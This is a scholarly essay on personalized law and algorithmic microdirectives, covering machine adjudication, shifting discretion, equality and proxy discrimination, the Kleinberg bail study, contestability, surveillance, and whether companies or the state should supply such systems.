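Endicott and Yeung object more firmly to adjudicative microdirectives, their term for predicted rulings that the state makes binding. They imagine a senior tribunal with a long backlog of simple cases. It could appoint a junior tribunal of newly qualified solicitors, who would hear the parties and give reasons but sometimes disagree with the senior tribunal. Or it could commission software that perfectly predicted its own decisions, and treat the predictions as its rulings.

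Endicott and Yeung prefer the junior tribunal, despite its mistakes, because its members would listen to evidence and argument and then apply the law. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller considered this the essence of adjudication. The software would only report what somebody else would have decided. Endicott and Yeung say that an account of how the software weighed the facts would not change this, because it would explain how the result came about without justifying it.

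Parts of Casey and Niblett's 2019 essay are relevant to this argument, although the essay predates it. They say that written opinions may rationalise decisions that judges reached on other grounds, and that trial judges constantly make rulings without writing an opinion. They would look for accountability in how people chose the algorithm's objective, selected the data, wrote the program and audited the results. They also argue that lawmakers should compare an algorithm with human judges and with blunt rules, not with perfection.

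Endicott and Yeung already accept that human judging is partly arbitrary, so these points count against an idealised picture of judges that they do not hold. Their main objection is that nobody is responsible for a machine's ruling in the way that a judge is responsible for hers, and the 2019 essay does not answer it. Openness about the objective does not help much, since Casey and Niblett recommend imitating judges where lawmakers cannot agree on an objective. In such a field, no legislature has stated a purpose and no judge decides the case. The comparison with human judges also depends on the assumption that good results are enough to make the system legitimate, which Endicott and Yeung deny.

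The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Endicott and Yeung assume that nobody can appeal the machine's decisions. They say in a footnote that a system with appeals might be compatible with the rule of law. For example, a government could let software decide small claims and give anyone who objected a hearing before a human judge.

Language models also complicate the argument, because Endicott and Yeung were writing in 2021 about software that finds patterns in past decisions. A language model can write an opinion based on each side's arguments, as Posner and Saran's experiments show, so the parties could take part roughly as Fuller described. Endicott and Yeung anticipated machine rulings indistinguishable from human ones and still denied that these would be judgments. Their case against rulings by a language model depends mostly on the fact that nobody would have to answer for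 them.

### Where the discretion goes

Casey and Niblett want to keep human intervention to a minimum where precommitment matters or where the aim is to overcome human bias, but they do not rule it out elsewhere. A person should correct an algorithm's obvious mistakes, such as misidentifying an object in a picture. But sometimes a result looks wrong only because the algorithm has found a connection that nobody expected, and an official who overrode it would lose the benefit of using the algorithm.

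If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a crime, the mistake is plain, but if she jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. Kleinberg and his colleagues could estimate how often this happened only because some judges were more lenient than others. An algorithm that treated every case consistently would remove that evidence, so Casey and Niblett suggest that it might need some deliberate randomness to let people keep learning from its mistakes. Without it, officials who could override the system would tend to notice when it had been too lenient and miss when it had been too harsh.

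Markou, writing in June 2026 against Aidid and Alarie, argues that automation moves discretion rather than reducing it. He says it passes to the people who choose which facts to record, which past cases to train the system on, where to set thresholds and how to handle exceptions. In the invented speed formula, for instance, engineers who counted near-misses as well as accidents might double the measured danger of the road and so lower every driver's limit without a vote. A driver could contest her fine, but a court would find it hard to review the decision to count near-misses. Changing that decision later might mean buying and testing a new system, so a question that lawyers used to argue about would become a procurement decision.

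Precommitment is only a partial answer to this, because an official could build an unfair threshold into the system beforehand. Casey and Niblett worried that private suppliers might similarly manipulate a system or favour their business allies, so they called for public suppliers or regulation of private ones. The openness they want about data, programming and audits would also expose many of the choices that worry Markou, but he wants people to be able to challenge and change those choices too. He also proposes that a different system, run by a different body, review automated decisions, because the same model would just repeat its decision on appeal.

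Markou also defends the slowness of legal procedure because he thinks it helps make law accountable. He draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who distinguished expectations that people revise when events contradict them from expectations that they keep. A forecaster who predicted sunshine and got rain should change the forecast, but a court that hears of a theft does not conclude that the rule against theft was wrong. Hearings, reasons and appeals give people time to uphold a rule in one case and argue for changing it in another. Markou thinks a system that constantly updated its commands would treat laws like forecasts. He would therefore require a review period between detecting a violation and imposing the penalty, with a responsible person involved at each step.

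His example of useful friction is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of a computed risk score in sentencing. The defendant lost, but he could bring the challenge, the court had to answer it, and scholars then criticised the answer at length.

The comparison with forecasts fits some microdirectives poorly. When a speed limit drops because of rain, the legislature's objective stays the same, and a driver who ignores the new limit has still broken the law. The comparison fits better where new data change the objective itself or where punishment follows automatically. Delay may protect a driver contesting a fine but hurt a worker waiting to learn whether she is an employee. Markou accepts that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, and that someone could agree with his whole description and still prefer the automated system. He claims that this person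 would be choosing a substitute for law rather than a better version of it.

### Perfect compliance and the rule of law

In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Klaus Günther (2026), a law professor in Frankfurt, discusses both laws that tell everyone exactly what to do and technology that leaves them unable to do anything else. A driver who sees a speed bump still has to slow down, whereas a control module in the car would do it for her. Günther fears that people who never had to interpret a rule or choose to follow it would lose their capacity for moral judgment, and with it their ability to criticise unjust laws. He also fears a loss of solidarity, because people who each received their own commands and did not know anyone else's could no longer put themselves in one another's place.

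The fear about moral judgment applies mainly to physical enforcement. Günther argues for it without evidence about how people behave, and a driver whose car keeps to the limit still has many other occasions to use her judgment. He accepts that the question is one of degree and that it would be hard to object to a device that kept a drunk driver from starting the car. His point about solidarity applies more broadly, to any private, personalized command, even one that people are free to disobey, but not to a traffic light that everyone at the junction can see.

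In *Will the “Legal Singularity” Hollow Out Law’s Normative Core?* (2019), Robert Weber raises a related objection to the legal singularity, which he imagines as software whose workings nobody can understand. People could plan their lives around its answers, which is one reason to want predictable law. But Weber finds a deeper reason in John Locke, who valued predictable law as a check on arbitrary power. Law can serve that purpose only if citizens can understand it, demand reasons for it and contest it. Weber adds that law should apply to people generally because what they have in common outweighs their differences, an idea that would be hard to sustain if the legal system treated each person as a unique collection of data.

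According to Markou, Aidid and Alarie reply that the law has never met these standards. Citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to find out what it requires, and negligence law and tax law already treat people differently according to their circumstances. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ordinary people can easily plan around the law today. It is a weaker answer to Weber's point about arbitrary power, because a citizen who finds a statute baffling can still demand that somebody justify it, while nobody could justify the answers of the software Weber imagines. Still, Weber does not think the outcome has to be bleak. He suggests that if the rule of law did less to make government legitimate, people might insist on closer democratic control of the algorithms.

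## Equality before the law, opacity and surveillance

In the earlier example, a novice driver had a limit of 48 miles per hour and an experienced one 60. The state applied the same test of danger to both women but gave them different rules. This is equal treatment if equality before the law means judging everyone by the same criteria, but not if it means giving everyone the same rule.

### The same rule or the same criteria

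Ben-Shahar, in *What Is Personalized Law?*, defends the same criteria. The blindfold on statues of Justice represents the idea that judges should ignore who the parties are. Ben-Shahar would remove it because he thinks ignoring relevant differences between people is itself unjust. He quotes the American judge Felix Frankfurter: "there is no greater inequality than the equal treatment of unequals". A $100 parking fine hurts a poor driver more than a rich one, and Finland already sets traffic fines by income. In the University of Chicago Law School's *What If We Each Had Our Own Laws?* (2022), Ben-Shahar adds that educated and affluent people get most of the benefit from consumer protections meant for the weak.

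Ben-Shahar also denies that personalized law would stereotype people, arguing that an algorithm would combine many factors and give each a small weight, so that each person would be "a pool of one". This claim is doubtful because, as *Precision justice* explains, risk tools compare a person's data with the records of people "like" her. Adding factors narrows the comparison group, but each factor's weight still comes from how other people behaved.

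Personalized rules may also be unstable. Gillis (2024) shows in *Unstable Personalized Law* that small changes to a credit model's training data can change individual borrowers' scores without changing the model's overall accuracy. A driver's personalized speed limit might similarly rise from 48 to 55 after a routine update, although nothing about her had changed.

Endicott, in *Law is Impersonal*, accepts much of what Ben-Shahar and Porat want but says that general rules can deliver it. In their book, they imagine a driver who is fined $97 for a parking offence that cost his lower-paid friend $39. A published rule could do that by multiplying the basic fine by 2.5 for people in the upper income band. General rules likewise set British income tax according to income, marriage and pension contributions. Endicott objects to a tax bill calculated from a mass of data about what each person can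 afford, because the state could give no reason for it except the machine's output. On this view, a speed limit of 48 would be acceptable as a published rule for all new drivers but not as the output of an unintelligible model.

Other critics ask what would keep the criteria fair. When everyone has the same rule, people with little influence benefit from the complaints of people with more. In *Privatizing Personalized Law*, Verstein gives the example of companies that write standard contracts to attract well-informed customers and give careless customers the same terms. *The Political Economy of Personalized Law* (2024) argues that uniform rules can protect minorities and make injustice easier to detect, and that personalization weakens legal activism. A town's mayor and richest residents would want an absurd town-wide speed limit changed, but with personal limits they might get only their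 own corrected. Verstein notes that weak customers can also subsidize strong ones under uniform terms, so uniformity does not always help the vulnerable.

Mayson, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests that people might also lose the communal experience of complying with shared rules. Ben-Shahar himself concedes that personalization suits constitutional rights poorly, because their value is largely public, and that the law must not classify people as more dangerous merely because society has discriminated against them.

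### How a forbidden factor gets back in

That last condition is hard to meet because of proxy variables, which are permitted factors that correlate with a forbidden one. Suppose a town bars its speed-limit system from using race but lets it use postcodes. The town has 500 Black and 500 white drivers. The north has 400 white drivers and 100 Black drivers, and the south has 100 white drivers and 400 Black drivers. The south has more recorded accidents, so the system sets a limit of 48 there and 60 in the north. Four fifths of the Black drivers then get the lower limit, compared with one fifth of the white drivers, although the system holds no data on race.

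The southern drivers may only seem more dangerous because the police record minor collisions in the south and ignore them in the north. Deleting the postcode would help little if the age of a car or the length of a commute also indicated where the driver lived. Ben-Shahar replies that using many factors reduces the effect of any one, but twenty factors that each correlate weakly with race may together predict it closely. Removing race from the data can also backfire, because a programmer would need to know whom the biased records affected to correct for them.

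### The bail study

Casey and Niblett's main evidence that an algorithm can reduce bias is the bail study by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. It covers 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The study is now rather old, and its method, which combines many small decision trees, is much simpler than a language model. The researchers gave the program facts that judges also had, such as the current charge and the criminal record, but not the defendant's race. The program estimated the chance that each defendant would miss a court date, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. For convenience, the study calls missing a court date "crime".

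Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the program rated as the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. The researchers simulated what would have happened if the court had released people strictly in order of predicted risk. Crime would have fallen by 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail would have fallen by 41.9 percent with the same amount of crime. The table converts the rates in the 2017 working paper by Kleinberg and colleagues into numbers per 1,000 defendants.

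| Who decides | Jailed | Released and failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 264 | 113 |
| Algorithm, same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
| Algorithm, same number of failures | 154 | 113 |

These results are partly guesswork, since nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers assumed that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. That assumption would be wrong if judges had relied on information that wasn't in the data. In the paper's example, judges might jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo. The young defendants they released would then all be people without such tattoos, and their good behaviour would make the jailed ones look safer than they were.

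The researchers checked this in two ways. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so they could compare strict judges with lenient ones. The strict judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. The researchers also tested the worst case, in which everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear. The algorithm still achieved 58 percent of the original gain, or about 14 percent less crime. The finding that judges misjudged risk therefore looks solid, but the size of the benefit is less certain because the simulation assumes that courts would follow the ranking exactly.

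The results on race are weaker than Casey and Niblett suggest. They write that the algorithm reduced racial disparity by focusing on nonracial factors, even though its developers had only crime and detention in mind. According to the 2017 working paper, 88.9 percent of the people whom judges jailed were Black or Hispanic. When the algorithm made the decisions without data on race, the share was 90.1 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disparities fell only when the researchers capped the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail, which required using each defendant's race. The cap led to very little extra crime.

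### Bias as a choice of objective

Casey and Niblett's general reply to the charge of bias still holds after this correction. They deny that there is a simple trade-off between accuracy and fairness, because accuracy only means success at whatever objective lawmakers chose. If a system cuts crime but widens inequality, lawmakers have to decide how much each matters. Researchers can audit the results, as they do with judges, and Casey and Niblett think a bias is probably easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. The cap is a good example, because a programmer can apply it to every case at once, whereas a court system would have to change the habits of hundreds of judges.

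Choosing the objective is still difficult. Casey and Niblett cite a proof that no risk score can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness. Huq (2019) would judge criminal justice algorithms by their long-term effect on racial stratification, which a court could not determine from one year's detention figures. Casey and Niblett expect personalization to stall if lawmakers refuse to answer such questions. That seems optimistic, since the town with the postcode system could install it without anyone having raised them.

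Later evidence on risk tools is mixed. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts recidivism no better than inexperienced online workers. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same result when they repeated the original experiment, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was larger when people were not told after each answer whether they were right. Mayson (2018) notes in *Bias In, Bias Out* that such tools tend to affect racial groups unequally.

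People may also use an accurate score unfairly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about fictional defendants, some with a risk score and some without. The score lowered the chance of jail for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for poorer ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. A microdirective applied without a judge would avoid this effect, but the effect could return wherever officials could override the system.

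Correcting a bias also requires someone with a reason to look for it. In American law, one such reason is disparate-impact liability, which can make an organisation liable for a practice that harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. Proxy variables typically cause this kind of harm. Banks and Wu (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, report that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using this form of liability. Casey and Niblett, writing in 2019, did not discuss what would happen if organisations came under less pressure to audit for bias.

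### Contesting one command

A driver who thinks her limit was wrong may struggle to challenge it. Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, ask whether a person accused by a computer may inspect its workings, and what cross-examination would mean when the witness is a machine. They also ask how anyone could find and understand all the microdirectives relevant to her case. They cite breathalysers as a precedent: courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, yet manufacturers and judges have often refused to let defendants see the code. The few who got access usually needed years of expensive litigation.

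Casey and Niblett had answered part of this in 2019. They consider the human brain even more of a black box than a machine-learning system, so they want openness about the human choices behind the program and about audits of its results, not about the computer's reasoning. Verstein also sees an advantage in a formula with twenty weighted factors, because it shows exactly how much each one counts, which an ordinary statute rarely does. Commercial practice has been less open. COMPAS, for example, uses more than 130 variables that its maker has not disclosed.

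Even a thorough audit may not help an individual driver much. If a system issues a million speed limits a day and an audit finds that 99.9 percent are correct, a thousand a day are wrong. A driver who breaks one of those cannot use the audit to show that hers was wrong, and a court might take the 99.9 percent as a reason to disbelieve her. She needs to know what the system recorded about her, the road and the weather at that moment, and which version of the program was running. She could then ask for the calculation to be repeated with the correct facts. This would work even if nobody could explain the model, and Casey and Niblett could accept it without changing their argument.

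The comparison with judges also overlooks that a defendant, though unable to see into a judge's mind, can usually learn what evidence the judge considered, dispute it and appeal. Audits are better at finding errors that no individual would notice, such as speed limits that are always slightly too low in one district. Personalized law makes such errors harder for ordinary people to spot. Verstein points out that people can learn something about the speed limit from a neighbour's ticket for driving at 66, but only if the same limit applies to them.

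A recent arrest, though it did not involve a microdirective, shows why checking the facts can matter more than seeing the code. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* recounts how officers arrested Angela Lipps in July 2025 while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Facial recognition software had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail, first in Tennessee and then in Fargo, before a judge dismissed the charges on December 24. The software's maker had said that trained officers must corroborate a match independently. Lipps had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She needed someone to check it before the arrest, and an explanation of how the software compared faces would have added little.

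### What the system has to know

A road sign works without any information about who is driving past. A smart traffic light needs to detect cars but not identify them. A personal speed limit that changes with the conditions requires data on who is driving, where she is and how well she drives, updated throughout the journey. The system has to collect this data on careful drivers as well as dangerous ones. To punish disobedience, the state also has to store a record of what each driver did after receiving the command.

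Casey and Niblett concede that using personal data to tailor the law may violate people's expectations of privacy, since they may not know where their data goes or how the government uses it. They ask, but do not answer, whether citizens should have to consent, whether the state should pay them for their data and who should collect it. Ben-Shahar is more willing to give up privacy for safety. He says that if data-driven rules cut America's 40,000 annual road deaths by 30 percent, an assumed figure, they would save 12,000 lives. Some of that benefit would come from adapting speed limits to rain and traffic, which requires no personal data, so the case for using personal data depends on how many more lives it would save.

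Penney and Schneier fear that people under such surveillance would stop speaking and acting freely. They say studies, including some by Penney, have found that personalized legal threats from governments or companies have powerful chilling effects, but their essay gives no figures and does not describe the studies' methods. Verstein cites work by Niva Elkin-Koren and Michal Gal, whose evidence suggests that Americans share less of their sensitive data when they are more aware of government surveillance. These effects are more worrying for commands about what to say online than for a speed limit, which most drivers expect to obey anyway. Penney and Schneier would still allow automated commands in routine administration where fundamental rights are not at risk.

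Their example of an existing microdirective concerns speech. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American copyright statute, software scans the internet for infringing material and automatically sends takedown notices. Each notice tells a particular recipient to remove particular content or show that it is lawful. The example fits only partly, because the notice arrives after the person has posted the material and usually serves a copyright owner's objective rather than a legislature's. Casey and Niblett cite Dan Burk's point that private enforcers of copyright may concentrate on reducing infringement. An enforcer with that focus has little reason to care about lawful videos that its software removes by mistake.

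*Artificial Intelligence and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* argues that AI enforcement tends to concentrate authority in fewer hands and makes it easier to punish dissent selectively. A government that wanted to harass a critic could search her driving record for violations it ignored in everyone else. Precommitment would stop the government from changing her speed limit afterwards, but it could still choose whom to prosecute.

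### Companies or the state

Verstein concludes that private organisations are often better than the state at making personalized law. A company such as Google already knows where its customers' cars are and could send each driver a speed limit over the same connection, so involving a government department would only add a step. He thinks people would also share data more willingly if the state could not use it against them. Private rules get their legitimacy from consent. A commodities exchange, for example, might let a farmer hold more contracts than other traders and offer a discount to a trader who got a lower limit. Anyone who disliked the terms could often trade elsewhere.

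Eidenmueller reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He warns that a state that pursued personalized law uncompromisingly to maximise welfare would end in a "totalitarian dystopia". He also regards powerful companies as a danger, and wants the state to restrain their "wild" personalization rather than run an ambitious programme of its own.

Verstein's argument works best where people can leave. He accepts that a driver with only one road to her house cannot meaningfully refuse its owner's terms, and that a private company could not legitimately imprison people for speeding. He also sees a commercial advantage in secrecy, because a company will invest more in a good speed-limit algorithm if its rivals cannot copy it. He would accept opaque limits as long as drivers received their directives and someone could audit the software when necessary. Drivers would then have even less information for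 contesting a single command. For public roads, Casey and Niblett's preference for public suppliers or regulated private ones is easier to defend. They add that lawmakers should act early, since personalization is likely to be widespread long before any legislature deals with it.
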